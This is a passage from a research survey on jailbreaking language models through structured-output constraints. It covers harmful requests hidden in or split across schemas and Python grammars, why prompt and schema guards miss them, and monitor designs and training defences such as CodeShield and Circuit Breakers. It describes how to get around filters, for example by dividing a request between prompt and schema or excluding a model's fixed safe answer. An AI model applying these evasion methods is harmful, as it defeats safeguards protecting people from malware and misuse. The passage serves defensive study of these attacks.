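Many current models reason in free text before they answer, and a service can leave that reasoning unconstrained. This helps accuracy, though how much is disputed. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues let the model reason freely, applied the constraint only after a trigger token, and reported accuracy gains of up to 27% over ordinary generation. *The Format Tax* likewise finds that thinking first nearly removes the accuracy loss from structured formats. But *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) tested a small reasoning model on mathematics problems and found that accuracy fell from 63.2% to 51.2%, even though the constraint covered only the final answer. Accuracy stayed at 62.6% when the model first wrote a complete unconstrained draft and then produced the structured version from it.

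None of these three papers measures refusals, and the benefit may not carry over to them, because reasoning changes the probabilities $p_t$ but not the set of allowed tokens $V_t$. Even if a model became certain through reasoning that there is no photo, a yes-or-no schema would still force it to answer "yes" or "no".

Chen and colleagues' unmasked multiple-choice test gives the most direct evidence on whether thinking helps a model resist the attack. They ran Qwen3-8B with and without its thinking mode and compared the highest attack success rate each reached in any format. On the Chinese questions, thinking lowered the rate from 96.0% to 86.7%. On the English questions, the rate was about the same, at 98.3% without thinking and 99.7% with it. This comparison covers only one small model, and a stronger one may well use its reasoning better. Even if a model decides to refuse, though, the user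 will see the refusal only if the answer's schema allows one.

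## What do filters miss when part of a request is in the schema?

A mask doesn't affect a guard model's verdict. But a guard that receives only the prompt will approve a harmless prompt whatever the schema contains, and a more intelligent guard would do the same.

A second guard that reads only the schema can catch harmful wording that appears there in full, but it can't catch a harmful meaning that emerges only when the prompt and the schema are read together.

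### One sentence, two readers

Suppose a family is hiding a birthday present from Dana and asks two friends to check every note before she gets it. The friends should stop any note that gives away the hiding place. Each friend sees only half of each note. The first reads "Dana's present" and the second reads "is in the hall cupboard", but both halves also turn up in notes that reveal nothing:

| First half | "is in the hall cupboard" | "has not arrived yet" |
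|---|---|---|
| "Dana's present" | reveals the hiding place | harmless |
| "The umbrella" | harmless | harmless |

If the first friend objects to every mention of the present, the harmless note about the late delivery never arrives. If the second objects to every mention of the cupboard, Dana can't find the umbrella. Even careful friends cannot stop the one bad note without also stopping a good one, though a single reader who saw the whole note easily could. The friends could compare suspicions and stop a note only when both halves look slightly odd, but that wouldn't help here because neither half looks odd.

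With structured output, a request can be split between the prompt and the schema. The model receives both parts, either because the service shows it the schema or because the decoder makes it write the schema's fixed text. It can therefore combine them, which separate filters for the prompt and the schema cannot do.

A guard can miss a harmful request when the relevant words never reach it, as an experiment with images shows. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 harmful requests as text and then as pictures of the same text. Of two text-only guards, WildGuard blocked all 100 text requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the pictures. The test software had removed the images before calling these guards, so they let every harmless picture through as well. A guard that accepts images blocked 99 of the 100 requests in both forms.

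Product documentation doesn't always make clear whether a commercial filter reads the schema. Microsoft's *guardrails overview* lists four points where its filters can check an exchange: the user's input, a proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The schema is not on the list, though it could still reach a filter as part of the input. API7, whose gateway passes requests on to model providers, says its checks deliberately leave some fields out.

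### A harmful request entirely in the schema

Most of the direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested 13 models. Five were commercial models from OpenAI and Google, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other eight were open models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama up to DeepSeek-R1. They left out Anthropic's models because Anthropic's service did not yet enforce schemas, a feature it added in a November 2025 beta.

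The harmful requests came from five public test sets: AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, SorryBench and StrongREJECT. GPT-4o judged the answers. An attempt counted as a success only if it got past any guard in use and the model then gave specific harmful content. The test sets differ considerably in difficulty. When asked in plain words, GPT-4o rarely answered the AdvBench requests, but it gave harmful answers to 26.0% of HarmBench and 33.9% of SorryBench. Some of the attack's successes on those two sets are therefore requests the model would have answered anyway.

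In the first version of the attack, the prompt was harmless and all the harmful wording was in the schema. The guard, JBShield, examines the prompt and the model's internal response to it. On AdvBench, between 95.8% and 100% of attempts succeeded on each of nine models, and adding the guard didn't change the rate for any of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same guard cut the success rates of five ordinary, prompt-based jailbreaks to below 1%, including one that had worked every time without it. When the researchers moved the harmful wording from those five test sets into the schema, the success rates were identical with and without the guard.

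The attack worked about equally well with two programs for running models and two grammar engines, so a bug in any one of them can't explain its success.

Zhang and colleagues then had guards check the schema. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.7% of the AdvBench schemas, OpenAI's Moderation service flagged 90.2% and GPT-4o flagged all of them. Across three commercial models and the five test sets, checking the schema with Llama Guard lowered the average success rate from 95.8% to 7.9%. On HarmBench, 7.0% of the schema attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded, compared with 26.0% of requests made in plain words with no guard on the prompt. When the harmful wording sits in the schema in one piece, checking the schema with an existing guard is a simple but incomplete fix, since 16.6% of the SorryBench attacks on GPT-4o still got through.

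Schema checks are also useful for tools that come from outside servers. *COPEX* (2026) includes instructions for a guard model that audits tool descriptions and schemas before an agent reads them. The guard checks for instructions addressed to the agent, names that imitate well-known tools, and dangerous abilities such as exporting passwords. These are signs of a supplier trying to manipulate the agent. A schema in which a caller has hidden a harmful question may contain none of them, so a service exposed to both kinds of attack needs to check for both.

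### When neither part looks harmful

The second version of the attack divides the request so that the prompt and the schema each look harmless. Zhang and colleagues measured how often three guards flagged the AdvBench requests in this form:

| What the guard checked | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema containing the whole request | 97.7% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Schema containing part of the request | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
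| Prompt and schema together | 28.6% | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Parts sent in different turns | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The second row is for the setting used for the main results. In two other variants, Llama Guard's rates were 6.5% and 1.5%, and GPT-4o's were 17.7% and 5.3%.

Llama Guard's drop from 97.7% to 1.7% is expected, given the story of the two friends. The third row is more surprising, because a guard that reads both parts has all the information it needs, yet even the best of the three missed more than 70% of the requests. The researchers conclude that today's schemas are too complex for language models to audit reliably.

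Dividing a request hides it from guards, but the model under attack must also put it back together before answering, and weaker models often failed to do so. The attack's average success rate was lower on GPT-4o-mini (86.4%) than on larger models because GPT-4o-mini sometimes could not reassemble the request. In a test of Circuit Breakers, a defence based on further training, the undefended Llama 3 8B baseline produced harmful answers to 24% of 50 AdvBench requests when they were divided and 84% when they were placed whole in the schema.

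The study's main tables give two success rates for each result, first with a guard on the schema and then, in parentheses, without one. For GPT-5 on AdvBench, the rates are 94.4% and 96.0%. The range of 94.3% to 99.5% in the abstract averages the figures without a guard for four leading models. With Llama Guard checking the schema, the range is 92.7% to 97.8%.

### Where the figure of 75.8% comes from

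The abstract also reports that the divided attack still succeeds 75.8% of the time against a guard that reads both parts. This figure is for GPT-4o on AdvBench, with GPT-4o also used as the guard and to judge the answers.

Zhang and colleagues calculate success rates with a guard from two other measurements. If $D$ is the share of requests that the guard detects and $A$ is the success rate without a guard, they take the guarded rate to be

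$$A_{\text{guarded}} = (1 - D)\,A$$

The exact expression is slightly different. An attack succeeds against a guarded model if the guard misses it and the model then answers:

$$P(\text{missed and answered}) = P(\text{missed}) \cdot P(\text{answered} \mid \text{missed})$$

The researchers' formula replaces the last factor with the model's overall success rate. This is correct only if the requests that the guard misses are as likely to succeed as the ones it catches. That assumption could easily fail. A guard may mostly catch the most obvious requests, which the model would have refused anyway. The requests that it misses would then succeed more often than average, and the formula would overstate the guard's effectiveness.

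For the headline result, $D$ is 24.2% and $A$ is 99.8%, so the formula gives 75.6%. The published figure is 75.8%, which is 100% minus 24.2%, or the share of requests that the guard missed. It counts every miss as a successful attack.

The difference of 0.2 points is trivial, and the independence assumption hardly matters here either. Only 0.2% of the attempts failed without a guard, so the true rate must be between 75.6% and 75.8% however detection and success are related. The assumption could matter a lot for a less vulnerable model. Without a guard, 70.6% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini succeeded on the StrongREJECT set. If a guard detected 24.2% of those requests, the formula would give 53.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 46.4% to 70.6%.

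There is a little evidence that guards and models catch the same requests. In the experiment with images, Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that 3 of the 100 text requests produced harmful answers from an unguarded model, Qwen3-VL 8B. With Llama Guard 3, which blocked 81 requests, 2 did. If the guard's blocks were unrelated to the model's refusals, we would expect about 0.6. The counts are far too small to settle the question, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if most blocked requests would have failed anyway. The researchers also point out that a study can count the guard's blocks and the model's own refusals separately with no extra work, because the model never answers a blocked request.

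A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues' guarded success rates for the divided attack all depend on one detection rate. The main tables give these success rates for seven models and five test sets, and all 35 figures equal the unguarded rate times 0.983, give or take 0.1 points for rounding. That factor comes from Llama Guard's 1.7% detection rate on AdvBench. The tables therefore contain no separate evidence of how the guard performs on the other four sets. Its performance did vary between sets when the whole request was in the schema, as the SorryBench result showed.

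Even for AdvBench, the 75.8% success rate depends on the choice of guard. Llama Guard did better than GPT-4o when it read both parts, and its detection rate of 28.6% would give a success rate of about 71%. Elsewhere the study gives the joint guard's best detection rate as 18.5%, which would give about 81%. A service could also block whatever either guard flags, which would catch between 28.6% and 52.8% of the requests, depending on how much the two guards overlap. The data support the claim that most divided requests got past these guards, but not a figure as precise as 75.8%.

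### Copying out the words before judging them

GPT-4o answered 99.8% of the divided AdvBench requests, so it could evidently work out what they meant. When it acted as a guard and read the same two parts, it flagged 24.2%. A lack of ability doesn't explain this gap very well, so how a guard reads its material may matter as much as what it receives.

*BreakFun* (2025) studies a similar case, in which jailbreak prompts contain a schema written as Python code. No decoder enforces the schema, so the results concern how guards handle schemas, not how masks work. When three small models were used as safety judges on the full prompts, Gemma 3 12B flagged 70% of the harmful ones, Qwen3 8B 62% and Ministral 8B 50%. Llama Guard 4, a purpose-built guard of similar size, flagged 63%.

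In a different procedure, the judges first copied out every sentence and piece of quoted text in the prompt, leaving out the code. They then judged each item separately and flagged the whole prompt if any item was harmful. Detection rose to 100% for Gemma, 91% for Ministral and 87% for Qwen. Step-by-step reasoning without the copying raised detection by only 2 to 11 points, so most of the improvement came from the copying.

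The procedure raised false alarms on 1% or less of ordinary harmless requests and on 3% to 12% of borderline ones. Its false-alarm rate on everyday traffic full of schemas is less clear. An appendix describes harmless tasks placed in the same templates as the harmful ones, but the discussion of limitations lists harmless prompts with large schemas as untested. *BreakFun* presents the procedure as a way to measure the schema's effect on a judge, not as a finished defence. The procedure needs an extra model call for every request.

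This procedure would probably miss a divided request because it checks each item separately, and "Dana's present" and "is in the hall cupboard" would both pass. To catch the request, a guard would have to write out the combined meaning first and check that.

Removing structure can also make a guard worse. In two sets of tests in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% and 92% of harmful requests in the form of code, but only 21% and 12% after a model had rewritten them as prose. The rewriting evidently removed signs of harm that the code had contained. A careful design would therefore check both the original and the stripped version, although this doubles the number of checks.

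### Is it impractical to read the whole conversation?

In the last row of the table of detection rates, the two parts of the request arrive in different turns of a conversation. Zhang and colleagues reason that guards usually check one request at a time, so a guard that receives the schema no longer has the earlier prompt. The row's three figures (1.5%, 0.0% and 5.3%) are identical to those for one of the variants in which the guard received only the schema, so they may reflect that assumption rather than a separate test. Either way, they describe a guard that doesn't check earlier turns.

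Input checks in API7's gateway read the complete request by default, including earlier messages from the user, the model and any tools. Customers can limit the checks to the latest turn.

Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to audit the entire conversation at every turn, for three reasons. A harmful part could arrive at any turn, so the guard would have to keep rescanning a long history, which takes a lot of computation. The guard would also need a context window and reasoning ability close to those of the protected model, and GPT-4o's window is 128,000 tokens. Even a guard with a large enough window may miss a request whose parts are dozens of turns apart.

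Anthropic's published work weakens the argument about cost. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could defeat this pair by scattering a request through harmless material, or by getting the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. These attacks used ordinary text instead of a schema, but they worked for the same reason, which is that each classifier checked only part of the exchange.

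The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. They found that scattered requests often became recognisable once the model began to answer, because its reply put the fragments together. Paid testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one. The new system's rate is about half the old one's, but 2 is a small number and the two systems protected different Claude models.

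The first exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues then added a lighter first check for all traffic and kept the exchange classifier for suspicious cases. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations the protected model already computes. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system used 3.5% as much computation as the old pair. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness.

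A probe also avoids the objection about context windows, because it uses the protected model's own internal representation of the conversation and needs no second model with an equally long context window. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a probe combined with a language model consulted in fewer than 10% of cases. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Probes trained on short texts failed on long ones until the team redesigned them, and attackers who adapt to the defence still often succeed.

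Neither system has been shown to work on requests split between the prompt and the schema. Anthropic tested its system on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind tested its own on cyberattacks, both with ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues also checked only inputs, and an input probe can detect a schema only if the service puts it in the model's context. If the schema is applied only through the mask, its words first appear in the answer. An exchange classifier would process them there, along with the prompt and whatever the model wrote next, so it seems better suited to this attack than any guard in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It would be straightforward to test one on their divided requests.

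The evidence for the objection about requests scattered over many turns is mixed. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on cyberattacks divided into smaller tasks. When all the tasks were in one conversation, the monitor caught nearly every attack, with false alarms in about 5% of harmless sessions. When the attacker spread the tasks over several accounts, it caught about 20%. The researchers therefore built a second monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and adds up weak signs of misuse. A language model reads the related requests together only when enough signs accumulate, so about 99% of traffic has almost no delay. The second monitor's advantage over an ordinary one shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

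Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Their proposed monitors, which judge the agent's actions, scored 0.95 on divided requests (1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless transcripts, and 0.5 is chance). All 17 set-ups were poor at finding where the harm began, which a service needs to know to step in before the task is finished.

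*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a much worse result for a monitor that updates a running harm score after every turn of a conversation. The monitor caught 12.1% of successful jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 15.1% of harmless conversations. Each turn of these attacks looked polite and harmless, so it added almost nothing to the score. Access to the whole history did not help, because the monitor still depended on individual turns looking suspicious by themselves.

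## What happens when a model may answer only in code, and can training repair it?

When an open model runs without filters, its own behaviour is the only protection. Zhang, Lu and Li tested how well that protection works when a grammar allows only program code. They asked openly for malicious programs and hid nothing in the grammar, a standard set of Python rules of the kind developers use to prevent syntax errors.

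### Ten models, with and without a Python grammar

The researchers gave ten models the same requests with and without the grammar. They ran four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3 8B locally, and reached the other five through commercial services. OpenAI served GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, while Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, served OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and two models from the Chinese company MiniMax. These are no longer the newest models, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025.

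The requests came from two benchmarks. In *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) started from 392 public repositories related to malicious code and wrote requests that describe what such code does. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) introduced MalwareBench, which contains 320 handwritten requests in six fields. Zhang, Lu and Li used all 320, plus 182 from RMCBench. They left out the versions that wrap a request in a jailbreak prompt, so any increase had to come from the grammar.

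Each test ran three times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the answers for attack success and for malicious rate, the share of answers whose code carries out the request. The table averages the two benchmarks.

| Model | Attack success, no grammar | Attack success, Python grammar | Malicious rate, no grammar | Malicious rate, Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.4% | 83.1% | 22.0% | 54.1% |
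| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61.0% | 92.2% | 42.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9% | 84.3% | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.9% | 82.8% | 39.7% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.5% | 66.7% | 35.2% | 32.9% |
| **Average, local models** | **54.9%** | **81.8%** | **36.6%** | **54.6%** |
| GPT-5 | 32.0% | 52.8% | 15.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.3% | 52.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.9% | 65.5% | 7.5% | 26.9% |
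| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6% | 82.5% | 8.2% | 45.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 83.4% | 10.1% | 49.6% |
| **Average, hosted models** | **22.0%** | **67.4%** | **11.0%** | **36.6%** |

The attack success rate rose for every model on both benchmarks. On RMCBench, GPT-5's rate rose from 32.1% to 55.5%. Grammars for C++ and Java had a similar effect on the two models the researchers tested with them, so the effect is not specific to Python.

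The ordinary grammar also outperformed most purpose-built jailbreaks. It raised the average success rate by 27 points on local models and 45 on hosted ones, while the best competitor, a method aimed at coding models, raised it by 16 and 18. A method that builds a special harmful grammar for each request reached only 27.7% on the hosted models and averaged about 30% on the local ones, well below the local rate for asking plainly. Zhang, Lu and Li suggest that general-purpose jailbreaks make a model worse at programming, whereas code grammars are designed to make it better.

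The comparison methods did not include a simple instruction to reply only in Python, so it's hard to say how much of the increase comes from the mask and how much from the switch to code.

### Why plain requests often work

The success rates without a grammar are much higher than GPT-4o's 1.1% on AdvBench, but much of the difference comes from the requests. In RMCBench, 80 of the 182 requests contain an openly malicious word, and the other 102 only describe what the program should do. When Chen, Ning and colleagues tested 11 models in 2024, the models refused 60.8% of the requests with such a word and 28.4% of those without. Weighted by the number of requests, they refused about 43%, so they let through more than half of the set even without a grammar. Some of the descriptions may also fit legitimate work, such as testing how much traffic one's own server can handle.

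*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 collections of malicious coding requests and warns against comparing refusal rates between them. The collections differ in how they word requests, which kinds of malware they cover and who labels the answers. In MalwareBench, for example, 29 models refused an average of 60.9% of the plain requests.

In an unpublished test of 13 coding models, Young and Moody found that the models nearly always refused to explain a harmful topic but were more willing to write the matching program. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. This fits Zhang, Lu and Li's explanation that safety training happens almost entirely in natural language, as does RMCBench's finding that models refused only 11.5% of requests to complete or translate existing malicious code. But in RedCode, a benchmark for coding agents, agents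 rejected risky instructions more often when they came as code than as ordinary text.

The increase from a grammar also depends heavily on how much the model refused before, because a high starting rate leaves less room to rise. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 71.9% of the requests without the grammar, and the grammar added 12 points. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started at 28.4% and rose 55 points, ending at almost the same level.

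### Harmful answers and working programs

Under the RMCBench labelling rules, an answer can count as harmful without containing a working program, because written guidance on how to build malicious code is enough. The malicious rate is a stricter measure than the attack success rate, and it was lower in every test.

If every working program also counts as harmful, about two-thirds of the local models' harmful answers did what the request asked, with or without the grammar. For the hosted models, the share was 50% without the grammar and 54% with it. On average, the models gave many more harmful answers with the grammar, and those answers were about as likely to work as the ones given without it.

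On MalwareBench, the grammar's effect on the hosted models depends heavily on the measure used. Adding the grammar tripled their average attack success rate, from 21.9% to 65.7%, while their malicious rate grew tenfold, from a very low base of 2.6% to 26.1%. One possible reason is that a model without a grammar can discuss a request in prose, which a judge may find harmful even though it contains no usable program.

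Llama 3 8B is the exception. On MalwareBench, its attack success rate, which measures how many answers look harmful, rose from 48.7% to 70.1%, but its malicious rate, which measures how many of them work, fell from 34.0% to 27.0%.

The constraint itself may damage code in this way. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) examines harmless tasks in TypeScript, a language for web programs, with a checker that covers only part of the language. In one example, the checker blocks a call to a function that the program would define further down, so the model has to call an existing function instead. On one set of tasks, Gemma 2 2B assigned significantly lower probability to 35.8% of the programs it wrote under the constraint. If Zhang, Lu and Li's Python grammar had similar gaps, a more complete grammar could produce a higher malicious rate.

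A judge that reads code may also count programs that would fail when run. Young and Moody describe JAWS-Bench, a test in which seven models, working as coding agents, received the same RMCBench requests without a grammar. On average, the agents accepted 61% of the requests, but only 27% of all requests led to a program that ran from start to finish. Zhang, Lu and Li did not run the programs, so their malicious rate probably overstates how many would work.

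The researchers compared the judge with human labels on 100 random answers. The judge matched the labels 87% of the time for attack success and 85% for the malicious rate. A 13% disagreement rate is too small to explain the 45-point rise on the hosted models, unless nearly all the mistakes fell on answers written under the grammar, but it could easily explain Llama 3 8B's 3-point rise on RMCBench.

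Mistakes of that kind are plausible. Chen, Ning and colleagues checked their own judge, GPT-4, on 269 answers. People had labelled 38 of these as unclear, often because they contained only meaningless fragments of code, and GPT-4 labelled 27 of the 38 as harmful. A model that would otherwise refuse may well produce such fragments when it has to write code, and a judge with the same bias would then overstate the effect of the grammar. The malicious rate is less prone to this error, because a meaningless fragment doesn't do what the request asked for.

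### A single safe answer is easy to exclude

Under the Python grammar, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often avoided doing harm by returning the same short, harmless answer. When Zhang, Lu and Li changed the grammar to exclude that answer, GPT-5's attack success rate on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%, and its malicious rate from 44.0% to 53.7%. GPT-5-mini's attack success rate rose from 53.5% to 63.8%.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why such an answer gives little protection. Suppose that, under a grammar, a model gives one fixed harmless answer 80% of the time, other harmless code 5% of the time and harmful code 15% of the time. If the caller excludes the fixed answer and the others keep their proportions, the share of harmful code becomes

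$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.05} = 75\%$$

Suppose the model spreads the same 85% of harmless answers over many different programs, each with a probability of at most 1%. Excluding any one of them raises the share of harmful code from 15% to at most $0.15/0.99$, or about 15.2%. To exclude them all, the caller would have to forbid the structures they share, such as loops and functions, which harmful programs also need.

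### CodeShield and its order of preference

Zhang, Lu and Li's repair, CodeShield, uses this idea. It trains a model to refuse in words when the output can contain words, and to write varied, harmless code when a grammar allows only code. The order of preference is

$$\text{refusal} \succ \text{harmless code} \succ \text{harmful code}$$

The training method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which adjusts a model using pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises

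$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The score $s$ is positive if training has made an answer more probable and negative if it has made the answer less probable. The loss $L$ shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

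The researchers made the pairs as follows:

1. They took 744 requests for malicious code from a public safety dataset and used a language model to expand them to 2,000.
2. For each request, a language model wrote a refusal.
3. The model that they wanted to repair supplied the harmful code, which it wrote under a grammar.
4. For the harmless code, they drew five random programs from a public collection of coding exercises. The programs had nothing to do with the request.
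5. Each harmless program went into two pairs, once as the rejected answer against the refusal and once as the preferred answer against the harmful code.

This makes ten pairs per request, or 20,000 in all. The random draw provides variety, and nobody has to write a safe counterpart to each malicious program. The attack success rate tended to fall as the researchers increased the number of harmless programs per request from one to ten, while coding ability barely changed. They also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve that ability.

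Zhang, Lu and Li chose training over filters because local users can switch filters off and because filters slow down a hosted service. The second reason is weaker now that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built filters that read a model's internal activations and need little compute.

### Why more refusal training is not enough

For comparison, the researchers also trained the same models in the same way on ordinary pairs, in which the refusal is always the preferred answer and the harmful code the rejected one. The table gives the average attack success rate on the two benchmarks.

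| Model | Grammar | Original | Refusal training only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | none | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Python | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Python | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Refusal training made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B much safer in ordinary use but hardly changed its behaviour when a grammar restricted it to code. This is because the grammar rules out refusals, leaving only harmful and harmless code as possible outputs, and ordinary training pairs don't compare those two.

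Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model refuses 70% of the time, writes harmful code 27% of the time and writes harmless code 3% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the grammar filters complete answers and removes the refusals. Harmful code then makes up 27 of every 30 remaining answers, or 90%. If refusal training raises refusals to 97% and cuts both kinds of code by the same factor, to 2.7% and 0.3%, the model writes harmful code a tenth as often in ordinary use, but harmful code still makes up 90% of its answers under the grammar.

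Refusal training can also shift the balance between the two kinds of code. Under the grammar, it roughly halved the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B and cut it by about 20 percentage points for Llama 3 8B. With refusal training alone, the rate stayed at or above 45% for every model, while CodeShield brought it below 8% for all three. The difference between the two methods was largest for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. After CodeShield training, Qwen2.5-7B was safer with the grammar than without it, because it still gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of requests made without the grammar.

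### Coding ability and determined attackers

CodeShield's effect on coding ability differed between models. The researchers measured the share of programming exercises solved on the first attempt, averaged over the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 68.6% to 66.9%, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.3% to 51.5%, and Llama 3 8B fell from 53.7% to 46.9%. The researchers call the overall loss acceptable, but Llama's is substantial. Refusal training alone lowered Llama's score further, to 45.2%, so the harmless-code pairs probably didn't cause the drop.

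These benchmarks are general programming exercises, so they don't show how the model responds to a security specialist whose legitimate request resembles malware. Under a grammar that allows only code, a model that misclassified such a request as harmful would return unrelated code without an explanation, and a program that expected the right code might run it.

The researchers also tested CodeShield against an attacker who knows how it works. After each harmless answer, a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, revised the grammar to exclude that kind of answer, for up to ten rounds. Attack success rates changed little in either direction. The largest increase was from 3.3% to 8.6%, and the highest rate was 12.6%, both for Qwen2.5-7B.

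This test is encouraging but too lenient, because it counts only the answer from the final round, whereas a real attacker would keep the best answer from all ten rounds. The three repaired models are also small, and the main tests used the standard Python grammar. CodeShield might help less with a JSON schema that leaves few harmless options, and not at all with a closed list in which every option is harmful.

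Further training may also undo the repair. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six update steps its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Even harmless training can weaken a model's safety training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a version of Gemma 2 9B specially trained against harmful openings refused about 90% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction training reduced this to 10%. Anyone with a copy of an open model can do either kind of training.

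*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) presents SafeHold, a defence against harmful retraining of coding models. Across five models, harmful retraining without SafeHold cut the probability that a model opens its answer with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With SafeHold, the probability after retraining was 0.34–0.77. But a code grammar blocks the opening words of a refusal, so this measure can't show whether a model would stay safe when it may answer only in code.

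### Circuit Breakers under a schema

CodeShield changes which answers a model prefers. Another defence, Circuit Breakers, trains the model to divert the internal states it enters while writing harmful content. This should disrupt the harmful text in any format.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the schema attacks, compared an ordinary Llama 3 8B with a public version that has this training. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, so each request changes a result by two percentage points.

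| Attack | Ordinary Llama 3 8B | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based jailbreak | 82% | 6% |
| Request worded in the schema | 84% | 32% |
| Request divided between prompt and schema | 24% | 14% |
| Prompt-based jailbreak plus request in the schema | 94% | 78% |

Circuit Breakers clearly helped against the schema attack, though less than against the prompt attack. One reason may be that a disrupted model can't stop early under a schema and may drift back to the subject. The low figures for divided requests are weak evidence about the defence, because this small model often failed to reassemble the pieces.

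The combined attack is the most worrying result. Against the defended model, the prompt attack alone succeeded on 3 of the 50 requests and the schema attack alone on 16, but the two together succeeded on 39. At least 20 requests therefore succeeded only when the attacks were combined, though chance variation between runs may account for some of these. Zhang and colleagues think the jailbreak's wording keeps the recognisable harmful state from forming, and the schema then commits the model to a detailed answer. The experiment recorded only success rates, so it can't confirm this explanation.

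The defense did little harm to normal use. The researchers tested the defended and undefended models on harmless schemas at four levels of difficulty, 50 at each level, and counted how often the output matched the schema. Their scores differed by at most two percentage points at the three easier levels. At the hardest level, the defended model scored slightly higher, 54% against 48%. The test checked only the form of the output, not whether the content was as good.

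CodeShield has not been tested in a comparable way. Zhang, Lu and Li combined its code grammar only with plain requests, and the Circuit Breakers result suggests that a defence can look strong against two attacks separately and still fail when they are combined.

### Refusals that hold in the middle of an answer

A schema can fix text anywhere in an answer, so a model should ideally be able to stop continuing harmful text at any point. Qi and colleagues' deeper training covers harmful openings, and Lyu and colleagues extended it to the rest of the answer. They cut off a written refusal at 32 random positions and added 50 harmful tokens at each cut. They then picked the version that the model was most likely to continue harmfully and trained the model to go back to refusing from there.

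They tested the result on Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens, placed either inside a refusal or at the start of the answer. The figures are attack success rates.

| Training | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
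| Recovery at any position | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

The new training worked well against passages inside a refusal but was no better than the older method against long openings, where about one in five attacks still succeeded. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) likewise argues, based on tests with harmful openings of increasing length, that safety training should reach every stage of an answer.

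None of these experiments enforced a grammar. Under a Python grammar, a model with such training would have to continue with harmless code instead of an apology. CodeShield teaches models to write harmless code, but its training pairs contain complete programs, not harmful ones that switch to harmless code halfway. A model would need to learn both to write harmless code and to abandon a harmful response partway through in order to recover in whatever format the caller imposes.

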